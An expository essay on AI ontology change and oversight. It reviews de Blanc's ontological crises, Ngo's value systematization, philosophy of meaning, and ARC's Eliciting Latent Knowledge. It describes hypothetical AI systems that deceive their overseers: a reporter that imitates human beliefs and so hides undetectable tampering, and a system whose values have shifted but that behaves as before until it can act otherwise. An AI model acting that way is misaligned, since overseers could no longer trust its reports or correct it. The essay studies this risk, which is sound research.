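# The capability gap at which human overseers cannot detect an AI's reinterpreted concepts

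## What does it mean for an AI to reinterpret a concept?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Their main methods rely on overseers, who are people or weaker AI models standing in for them. Overseers rate a system's answers and actions, and developers train the system on those ratings. These methods assume that the overseer and the system mean the same thing by words such as "honest", "harm" and "consent", or at least that the overseer would notice a difference. A difference gets harder to notice as the capability gap grows, that is, as the system's abilities move further ahead of the overseer's. A system that understands medicine or human psychology far better than any person may come to represent the world in terms that no person uses. Its concept of harm could then change in ways that the people rating it cannot follow.

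An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that a mind or model uses to represent the world. A *world model* is a system's internal means of predicting what will happen, and every world model uses some ontology. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defines world models precisely. In its definition, an agent's world model includes a transition rule, which assigns a probability to each possible next state of the world, given the present state and an action. The list of possible states reflects the agent's ontology, because the agent cannot predict or want a difference that no state on the list records.

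Formal results suggest that capable agents have world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover the true dynamics of an environment from an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The paper also cites Richens and Everitt's 2024 result that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a model of causes and effects. Neither result implies that the model uses terms a person would recognise.

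People state their goals in an ontology too. Suppose a woman promised as a child never to eat fish, and counted everything that swims in the sea as fish. Later she studies zoology. Her old category splits into bony fish, sharks, whales, shellfish and more, and she has to decide whether the promise covers prawns. The wording of the promise hasn't changed, but what it forbids now depends on how she applies the old word to the new categories. If she concludes that prawns were never fish, she has made a *reinterpretation*, which is a change in what a concept in a system's goals refers to, made when the system's ontology changes.

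### When a goal loses its definition

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early formal account of how a machine could come to reinterpret a concept. His agents have a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's ontology, with higher numbers for better states. If the agent replaces its ontology with a more accurate one, the function no longer applies, because the states it was defined on are gone. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose ontology is based on classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may contain no reference to them. Before it can plan, the agent has to decide what its goal now refers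 to.

One approach is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. AIXI, a theoretical universal agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

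De Blanc proposed translating the goal, a utility function U, from the old ontology O₀ to the new one O₁. His procedure looks for a map φ from each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, or to a probability distribution over states in O₀. The value of a new state *s* is then U(φ(*s*)), the value of whatever *s* corresponds to in the old ontology. The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on the labels of their states, and he wanted ontologies with nearly the same structure to match up nearly one to one.

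To get this, de Blanc built a second map, from old states to new, and tested the pair by simulation. He translated a state in the new model into the old one, used the old model to predict the result of an action, and translated that prediction back. If the maps are good, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. He ran the same test in the other direction and also compared what each model predicts the agent will sense. He measured every mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searched for the two maps that minimized the total.

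In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran his search ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found gives the first three columns below. He did not calculate the fourth, but it follows from the same map.

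| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was "right end" | Value if the goal had been "third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The procedure preserves the original goal, as intuition suggests it should. It helps that the right end produces its own sensor reading in both models, which the map can use to match them. The other goal is preserved less well. In the old corridor, the third cell was both third from the left and next to the right end, so a programmer who wrote "third cell" would never have had to say which description they meant. In the new corridor, those are two different cells, and the procedure gives one the full score and the other half.

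De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, requires too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought it premature to look for algorithms when choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had picked Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the paper as a preliminary attempt whose main message is that small changes in ontology should leave utility functions nearly the same. That principle doesn't cover large changes, which are the ones that matter here. Classical atoms have no close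 match among quantum states, so any translation between them distorts something, and deciding which distortion is smallest is partly a decision about what to care about.

A different objection is that some agents would never have the crisis. If the designers write the goal and the agent's prior (its starting probabilities for the different ways the world might be) in the same ontology, every hypothesis the agent can consider is also in that ontology. If an agent whose prior covers only arrangements of classical atoms encounters quantum phenomena, it will either grow more confused or find some contorted arrangement of atoms that reproduces its observations. Either way, it keeps the old ontology, and its utility function stays defined. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is not very comforting, because the "temperature" that such an agent controls may be a feature of its contorted model,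 with no bearing on whether anybody in the room is cold. The objection also assumes a design that today's leading systems do not have. Nobody writes down a prior and a utility function for a large language model, which learns its concepts, and whatever goals it has, together in training.

### Old values as special cases

Systems of that kind could more plausibly reinterpret their concepts without a crisis. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo models this on scientific progress, in which physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as the product of traits that increased genetic fitness. His clearest moral example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians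 start with much the same intuitions as everyone else and move to caring mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict. But someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then decide that it matters only as a means to welfare, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful.

Ngo describes systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. How simple a value is depends on the agent's ontology, the concepts already in its world model, so the set of values that are easy to represent changes as the model does. Ngo expects an advanced AI to learn a mixture of values early in training. Its users approve of some, such as obedience and honesty, but reward others by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy whether or not it is. A system that values appearing trustworthy and forming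 emotional connections with people might systematize both into gaining influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might systematize them into doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting. Ngo does not think systematization is always bad, but he thinks it is hard to predict or detect, and he concedes that the whole account is very speculative.

A commenter on the post asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would ever switch to caring about W merely because W generates all three. The agent could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that this assumes X, Y and Z are well defined. Before Darwin, people had a notion, mixed with their theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. After Darwin, they realised that this concept had been underspecified, rather than keeping it and adding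 a new one. Similarly, "what counts as lying?" may have no answer in awkward cases until a broader principle supplies one. The commenter's counterexample was a desire that a particular gear turn once a minute, which a better understanding of the machine would not change. Both may be right about their own examples, but honesty, harm and consent look much more like the underspecified concept of fitness than like the desire about the gear.

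A better ontology also doesn't settle which reinterpretation an agent will make. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), also by Ngo, gives the hypothetical example of two people who hold the same rule against coercion. Both come to think of the mind as a collection of subagents with their own aims, which raises the question of whether it is coercion when one subagent uses strong guilt to press the others into line. One person decides that the rule concerns only the treatment of other people. The other applies it to their own mind as well, and stops letting the moral part impose its will on the rest.

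### Errors, bad lessons and lies

Several other failures can produce the same behaviour as a reinterpretation but call for different remedies. The simplest is factual error. If the woman who gave up fish eats a cod dumpling because she thinks it is cabbage, she is mistaken about the filling, but her concept of fish hasn't changed. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose world model is wrong because its map is mislabelled. Correcting the map fixes the error without changing the drone's goals.

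A system may also have learned the wrong concept in the first place. Suppose a boy learns the word "fish" from a fishmonger who sells only cod, and then promises not to eat fish. He eats mackerel with a clear conscience, and he has not changed his mind about anything. Similarly, an AI may learn to appear trustworthy because its raters mistook the appearance for the real thing. It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI mislearned a concept or reinterpreted it later, because a mislearned concept may not show until an unusual situation brings it out. The difference affects how far a good record can be trusted, since careful testing at the end of training can in principle catch a concept that was wrong from the start, but not a later change.

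Deception differs from reinterpretation because it means trying to make somebody believe something false. The woman who decides that prawns were never fish, and orders them in front of her friends, deceives nobody. An AI that has reinterpreted "consent" could likewise sincerely report that it always obtains consent. The two can still be connected. Ngo suggests that a system whose values have shifted might simply carry on behaving as before until it is in a position to do otherwise. Its idea of good behaviour would hardly need to change, but it would treat that behaviour as a means rather than an end in itself. He expects the shift into deception to be fairly continuous, with no sharp starting point.

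Knowing what people mean by a concept, using it in reports and being guided by it are different things for an AI. Reinterpretation, as defined above, concerns the last of these. A system could explain the ordinary meaning of "harm" perfectly, and use the word that way in its reports, while what it actually avoids is slightly different.

### Do goals survive a change of ontology?

This bears on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis, popularised by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, underlies the worry that a very intelligent machine might pursue something worthless, such as making paperclips, with great skill. If an agent states its goals in an ontology, and growing more intelligent changes that ontology, then its intelligence and goals are not independent, although people who use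 the thesis often picture intelligence growing while goals stay fixed. This counts against assuming that a particular agent, given a particular goal today, will have the same goal after it has learned a great deal more, but it gives no reason to expect the new goal to be kinder. It also does not refute the weakest form of the thesis, which says only that some possible agent exists for each combination of intelligence and goal.

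Some critics, such as Totschnig (2020) in *Fully Autonomous AI*, go further and argue that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Totschnig thinks precise technical wording would not prevent this, because technical terms rest on scientific theories. For example, an instruction that mentioned phlogiston would leave a modern reader unsure what to do. The computer science commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* distinguishes the fixed, measurable quantity that engineers often call a goal from goals in a more abstract sense. Under this distinction, both sides could be right, because a system could keep maximising the same number while its understanding of what the number stands for changes. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) treats the orthogonality thesis as the most rigorous form of a broader claim, that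 thinking about things more will not incline minds to certain values. The essay grants, in defence of the thesis, that the space of possible minds is very big.

Human values have sometimes survived changes of ontology and sometimes not. Students who learn quantum mechanics do not usually change their taste in art or stop loving their families. But LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* entry gives the loss of faith in God as its standard human case, in which goals that rested on the old view can become obsolete or even nonsensical. Many ordinary values did survive the theories of Copernicus and Darwin. This may be partly because people use several ontologies at once and seldom have any reason to think of a friend as a cloud of particles. It may also be partly because people correct one another when their values drift.

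Others can correct a person's concept only if they notice that it has changed. They are well placed to notice when they are *near-peers*, people whose concepts and abilities are close enough to hers that each can judge how the other applies a concept. The person herself is a poor judge of the change, because people tend to see their revised concepts as improvements. An AI far ahead of its overseers would have no near-peers among them. If its goals changed beyond recognition, its behaviour would probably look bizarre and somebody would investigate. But nobody would have a reason to investigate if its concept of harm matched the human one in every case overseers could assess and differed only in cases they couldn't.

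The *detection limit* is the point beyond which an overseer can no longer tell whether a system has kept a concept or reinterpreted it. This limit may well differ between concepts, so an overseer could be past it in biology but well short of it in everyday conversation. How large does the capability gap have to be before overseers reach the limit, and once they have, can anything besides their own judgement keep a concept's meaning fixed?

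## How do people notice that someone has changed a concept?

When the woman who gave up fish orders prawns, her friends can object immediately because they remember her promise, can see what is on the plate, and have used the word "fish" all their lives. They don't need a theory of meaning to do this, but philosophers have found it hard to say what the friends are checking when they judge whether she still means the same thing by "fish" as they do. The answer affects how far the same kind of check could work on an AI.

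### Plus and quus

The best-known treatment of the problem is the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. When somebody asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which works like this:

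- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done before fits both addition and quus, so we can't tell from her past answers which one she meant.

The sceptic doesn't dispute her arithmetic or her memory. He asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. She could cite the rule she learned at school, but he can give the words of that rule a deviant reading too. She could also cite her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked. But a man who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19, and most people would say he is bad at adding, not good at some other operation. Her dispositions also don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too large for anyone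 to take in during a lifetime, and a version of quus could differ from plus only for those numbers.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no such fact exists and asks the more practical question of when people may say that somebody means plus. They may do so when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and her mistakes look like slips in a procedure they recognise. In Kripke's everyday example, a customer hands a grocer a slip reading "five red apples". If the grocer counts out five red apples, each can assume that the other means the same by the words. If the grocer did something bizarre, his customers would lose their grounds for saying so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth and has nobody to disagree with him. Whatever seems green to him counts as green,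 so he can never find out that he has misapplied the word.

But a whole community can be wrong. Suppose every shopkeeper in a town learned to multiply from the same misprinted table, which gives 7 × 8 as 54. They would all agree on the wrong answer. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that a community's dispositions are as finite as one person's, so they too fit both plus and some function like quus, and adding more people doesn't settle which function they mean.

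The reply is that Kripke offers agreement as grounds for saying what somebody means, not as the fact that makes the statement true. The shopkeepers had good grounds to say that their neighbours could multiply, and they can withdraw the statement when somebody finds the misprint. Philosophers still dispute whether this leaves any facts about meaning. Some deny that following a rule requires a community. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that Crusoe could follow a rule alone if he acted regularly enough. Even if they are right, he would have nobody to point out his mistakes.

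If agreement is only evidence, it covers only the cases people have compared. Suppose a woman can add far larger numbers than any of her neighbours can, and her "plus" differs from addition only for numbers too large for them. By Kripke's standard, her neighbours may say she means addition, but they would be wrong. If they could follow her procedure, they might still notice the difference by watching how she works, because the standard covers procedure as well as answers.

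### Leaving it to experts

Most people couldn't pass a strict test on many of the words they use. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone can buy a gold ring and talk about gold without being able to tell gold from a good imitation. Her word "gold" still refers to gold because she defers to people who can tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, traces it to the general division of labour, since people who specialise in a subject learn more about its words than others do.

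This is encouraging for anyone worried about AI, because it means people can share a concept without sharing the knowledge behind it. It also means that a few specialists do most of the correcting for many words. If one jeweller starts to sell brass as gold, other jewellers will notice, and customers rely on them to do so. But if all the jewellers changed their usage together, customers might not find out for some time.

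Something like this can happen even when nobody has changed a concept, because specialists and the public have different concepts. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) gives the example of "hazard". Toxicologists apply the word to anything that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is, so even water counts. By the paper's account, toxicologists labelled coffee a cancer hazard, and a California judge, who probably took the word to mean "dangerous", ruled that consumers needed a warning. The judge deferred to the experts, as Putnam would expect, but he and they understood the word differently.

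### How often do people check?

In ordinary conversation, people often stop to sort out misunderstandings. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families. In 48.5 hours of this talk, listeners signalled a problem with what somebody had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

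Listeners mostly asked for clarification in one of three ways. They said something like "Huh?", without specifying what went wrong; "Who?", to ask for one missing piece; or "She had a boy?", to offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. In every language they tended to choose the most specific form they could, even though this left them with more of the work. The question and its answer together were, on average, about as long as the remark that caused the trouble. Checking takes little time, which is presumably why people do it so often.

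Asking for clarification takes the least effort between people who already understand each other fairly well. A listener has to follow most of a remark to ask "Who?", and nearly all of it to offer an interpretation. A listener who is completely lost can only say "Huh?", and the speaker usually responds by repeating the remark, which won't help if the listener heard it the first time. Dingemanse and colleagues also counted only the trouble that listeners noticed. Two people who attach different concepts to a word have no reason to ask for clarification if the conversation runs smoothly.

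Such hidden differences seem to be common. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged US politicians. Each person compared one target, such as "finch", with 36 pairs of alternatives, and answered every question twice. People gave the same answer both times 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. But two randomly chosen participants agreed only about half the time.

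The researchers then sorted participants into groups, using a statistical method that adds a group only if it explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept in their sample, and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second study, which asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, found similar numbers of versions. People agreed, for example, that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

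In the first study, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. Their guesses stayed near two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most participants believed they were in the majority.

People who make different similarity judgements may still agree on which birds are finches. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would very likely point to the same animals if asked to find the penguins at a zoo. Similarity judgements measure what people associate with a concept at least as much as which things it applies to. The participants also answered alone, so the study doesn't show whether they would have discovered their differences by talking.

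The 2019 study by Martí and colleagues tested more directly what people apply words to. They gave 104 people awkward cases and asked, for example, whether making true but misleading statements is honest, and whether it is justice when a murderer is killed. They estimated about five distinct concepts per word, and people again overestimated how many others would agree with them. The researchers chose cases that would bring out disagreement, so the result is weak evidence of how often people differ in everyday use. But a reinterpreted concept is most likely to show in awkward cases.

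These studies suggest that people quickly fix a misunderstanding once it causes trouble but are poor at suspecting one beforehand. An overseer's feeling that they and an AI mean the same thing by "honest" is therefore weak evidence that they do, since people have that feeling about each other whether or not it is true.

### Judging somebody who knows more

The friends of the woman who gave up fish know about as much about seafood as she does. The closest human case with a larger knowledge gap is probably a lay person judging an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Scientists can judge a colleague partly by comparing her claims with their own views of the subject, but a novice doesn't know enough to do this. Most of an expert's supporting claims are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice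 can't tell whether they are true. The novice therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, of which Goldman lists five kinds.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, reviewed the same list and argued that it fails in the lasting disputes where novices most need help. The last column below combines his objections with limits Goldman himself pointed out.

| Evidence | Why it might help | When it fails |
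|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | A practised debater can outshine a real expert |
| Agreement from other experts | Independent judges are unlikely to share a mistake | The others may be following one leader, and it takes an insider to tell |
| Ratings and credentials | People who know the field vouch for the expert | The novice must know which assessors to trust, and both sides may have good credentials |
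| Interests and biases | An expert with a reason to mislead deserves less trust | Both sides may have something to gain, or a whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | The novice can now check some of the expert's past answers | Experts may dispute what counts as a success |

Some of this evidence can be quite informative, even to a novice who knows nothing about the subject. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

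Agreement among experts is easier to misread, and Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim H. The weight of this evidence depends on how much likelier X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

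P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower who believes whatever X believes, both of these probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to copy X whether X is right or wrong. For example, if X is a guru whose ratio is 4, a thousand blind followers leave it at 4, while one independent and equally reliable colleague would raise it to 16. The same problem would arise if copies of an AI model vouched for one another.

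Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today can become easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that she knows something, without learning any astronomy. Levy replies that this works less often than it seems to. For example, a driver can tell that his new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

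Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's list to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but not to establish trust from nothing. That seems right for public disputes in which one side is working hard to imitate expertise. It doesn't refute Goldman, who claimed only that novices can sometimes do better than blind trust. Both Levy and Goldman are discussing whether an expert is right, and they can mostly assume that expert and novice agree on what would count as being right. The astronomer and the people of Santa Fe, for example, mean the same thing by "eclipse". Track records are less useful when the meaning has changed. A patient can confirm that his toothache has stopped, but if his dentist says she "saved" the tooth, he may not know whether she means the living tooth or only the part he can see.

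### The child and the juice

The gap is wider when the overseer lacks the concept altogether. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) gives the example of young children who watch somebody pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The children believe the tall glass holds more because they have not yet acquired the adult concept of volume. An adult and a child may therefore struggle to agree on a fair share of juice, even if both want to be fair.

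Rane and colleagues use this to argue that concept alignment is a precondition of value alignment. They say that an AI and people must understand the world through the same concepts before developers can give the AI human values. Fluent language doesn't prove that they do. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nothing in the speaker's behaviour would show which. People still understand each other because they have similar bodies and experiences, and because they adjust to each other as they talk. Rane and colleagues want AI systems that can adjust in the same way. They also want stronger evidence of shared concepts from an AI than from a person, because an AI lacks the shared background.

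It is surely hard to explain a value to somebody who lacks the concepts in it, but sharing those concepts would not be enough. An adult can know exactly what a child means by "more juice" and still choose whether to pour equal amounts or only make them look equal. An AI that has every human concept would have the same kind of choice.

The example looks worse if the child is the overseer. The child complains when an adult pours equal amounts of juice into different glasses, but may thank an adult who keeps most of the juice and serves the child a little in a tall, thin glass. The child has seen everything and answered sincerely, yet still rewards the wrong adult. Asking questions won't help much, because the child can't yet follow the answers.

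### What correction needs

These cases suggest four conditions for people to notice and correct a changed concept. Nobody has tested whether they are sufficient, and the studies of hidden variety suggest that people miss many differences even when all four conditions hold.

To notice that they mean different things by a word, two people need *shared test cases*, things to which they both apply it. Nobody notices that a person means quus until someone asks her about a number above 56. The person checking also needs *comparable discernment*, the ability to tell a correct application from an incorrect one. The child who watches the juice has a good test case but lacks the discernment to judge it.

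Another condition is that people can question whoever changed the concept. The friends can ask the woman why prawns don't count as fish and follow her explanation well enough to object to it. Finally, the change must have consequences for the person who makes it. A grocer who miscounts apples loses customers, and a woman who breaks her promise may lose her friends' respect. If she didn't care what they thought, they could notice the change but have no way to correct it.

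When an AI becomes much more capable than its developers, they first lose comparable discernment, the ability to judge cases about as well as it does. They can still give it as many test cases as they like, ask it questions that it will answer fluently, and retrain it when they dislike what it does, which works somewhat like a penalty. They can do all of this without matching its abilities. But to tell whether it applied "harm" correctly to a new drug whose effects it understands much better than they do, they would need abilities close to its own.

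Without discernment, the other conditions help overseers much less. Overseers learn nothing about the concept from a test case they can't judge. If they ask a question and can't assess the answer, they learn mainly whether it sounds convincing. They can even penalise correct behaviour, as happens to the adult who pours equal amounts. Overseers keep some discernment when they can check the results later, as with Goldman's eclipse. Other AI systems might supply some of the discernment people lack, if people had grounds to trust those systems.

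Overseers could easily miss that an AI had reinterpreted a concept, because they can still check simple cases despite a capability gap. They could see, for example, that the AI calls a broken leg a harm and a haircut harmless. By Kripke's standard, agreement in enough cases, especially simple ones, entitles them to say that the AI means what they mean. They would be just as entitled to say this after the AI reinterpreted the concept.

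## Why can an AI pass every check and still not mean what we mean?

Overseers who can check only simple cases will approve any AI that gets those cases right. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe how such an AI's answers could mean something different from what its overseers think, and why the obvious remedies might fail. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check.

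### A diamond in a vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and motorised parts that can stop even a sophisticated robbery when operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the controls are too complicated for her, so she has an AI run them.

The core of this AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. People can't tell which actions keep the diamond safe, because they can't follow the actions and the videos look the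 same.

The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough AI might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues also disliked an endless contest between the owner and her security system, and preferred to use information the predictor already has. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond.

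The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, the authors assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of how facts depend on one another. Each node is something that can take different values, such as whether a robber got in, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The net gives the probability of each value of a node for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Someone who has observed some nodes,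 such as the video, can then calculate how likely each value of the others is.

The two nets may have different nodes. The human's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a node for each point in space that records what is there. In this simple setting, the nodes of each net are its ontology.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* uses what the predictor has inferred about all those points to work out which of the human's locations the diamond is in, and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

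Here *s* is everything the predictor has inferred, and *v*(*s*) is the actions and video that a person would see. The direct translator answers T(*s*), where T translates into human terms. The human simulator answers H(*v*(*s*)), where H is the human's own reasoning from what she sees. The overseers also label the training cases with H(*v*(*s*)), because they see only the actions and video, so the simulator matches every label. The translator does too, as long as the overseers label only cases they have understood, because in those cases T(*s*) and H(*v*(*s*)) are the same. The table shows the answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

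| What happens | What the camera shows | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber gives up | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robber clumsily puts a picture in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | The picture going up | No | No | No |
| The robber fakes the camera feed without a trace, then takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

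Only the last case separates the two reporters, and it is no use for training. If the overseers can't detect the tampering, they will either leave the case out or label it "yes", which would favour the simulator.

An AI can understand English and still pass every check with the wrong meaning, because its word "diamond" is tied to what people would believe about the diamond. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts this as a failure only if the system understands the question, which it might show by predicting what people would say about almost any hypothetical case. Such a system knows what people mean but doesn't report in those terms. If the overseers then choose plans based on its reports, the wrong meaning also affects what the vault does.

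Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as honest if it gives the value the AI itself considers most probable, given what it has observed. Their first result is that if evaluators make mistakes in training, in a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that earns the most reward it can will reproduce their judgements, mistakes included. Their second is that even if evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that imitates them, if the method has no preference between AIs that do equally well on the training cases. For example, an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from faulty code may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, and nobody would notice until it met a bug too subtle for the engineer.

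The second theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but developers could still succeed. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others that score equally well, and a developer might be lucky or clever enough to use a method that favors honest ones. The theorems also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This makes them more worrying in one way, because the problem can arise without any difference in ontology. The AI only has to know more than its evaluators or draw better conclusions from the same evidence.

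### Looking for better labels

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions on paper. One person proposed a training method, and another looked for any possible case where it would fail. A single plausible counterexample was enough to reject the method. They started with ways to collect data that the human simulator would get wrong.

One way to penalize a reporter that imitates a human observer is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observer, and use the operator's own account as the label. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer and lose points.

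But the reporter could imitate a better observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It would then do as well as the direct translator against anything a human operator could devise. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows, because even perfect reasoning within the human's net can't use a fact that isn't in it.

People could try to learn the missing facts. AI assistants might speed up science so much that human understanding kept pace with the predictor's, and operators could then use what they learned to produce harder cases. This proposal relies on the kind of assistance that debate between AI systems might provide, and it assumes for the sake of argument that the assistance would work perfectly.

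Their counterexample depends on the cost of training. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Scientists learn very differently, and for some kinds of knowledge gradient descent may be much cheaper. A network that predicts how proteins fold may cost far less to train than one that can also explain the folding to people. They wanted a solution that added little to the cost of training an AI, since otherwise somebody would have a strong incentive to build the cheaper, unsafe version. Within that budget, scientists might never learn everything the predictor had learned. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed humans the budget could produce, and its answers would never contradict a training label.

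The last proposal, *imitative generalization*, was to let people benefit from gradient descent themselves. It searches for the change to the human's own net that would let a person make the best predictions. People then adopt the new net and use it to label cases. If the search works as well as the predictor's training did, people end up with a model of the world as good as the predictor's.

### When "diamond" has no node

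The search selects for good predictions, so nothing in it favors keeping the concepts people care about. People want it to improve their theory of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but the net that best predicts the video may not contain those nodes. A person who adopted that net could predict every frame and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

The authors call this an ontology mismatch, and they call the task of finding what in the AI's model corresponds to human concepts *ontology identification*. In a footnote, they add that the new net might instead keep the node but change its meaning, which they considered just as bad, or worse if the human didn't notice. An unnoticed change does seem worse, because someone whose net has lost "diamond" at least knows that she can't label the cases, whereas someone unaware that the node's meaning has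 changed will go on labelling them with confidence.

An AI's concepts could differ from ours in several ways. It might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, though the authors used this mainly as a convenient example and didn't consider it very likely. It might forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. The authors worried most about messy differences that people would have no language to describe. They also thought it possible that large language models think mostly in human concepts.

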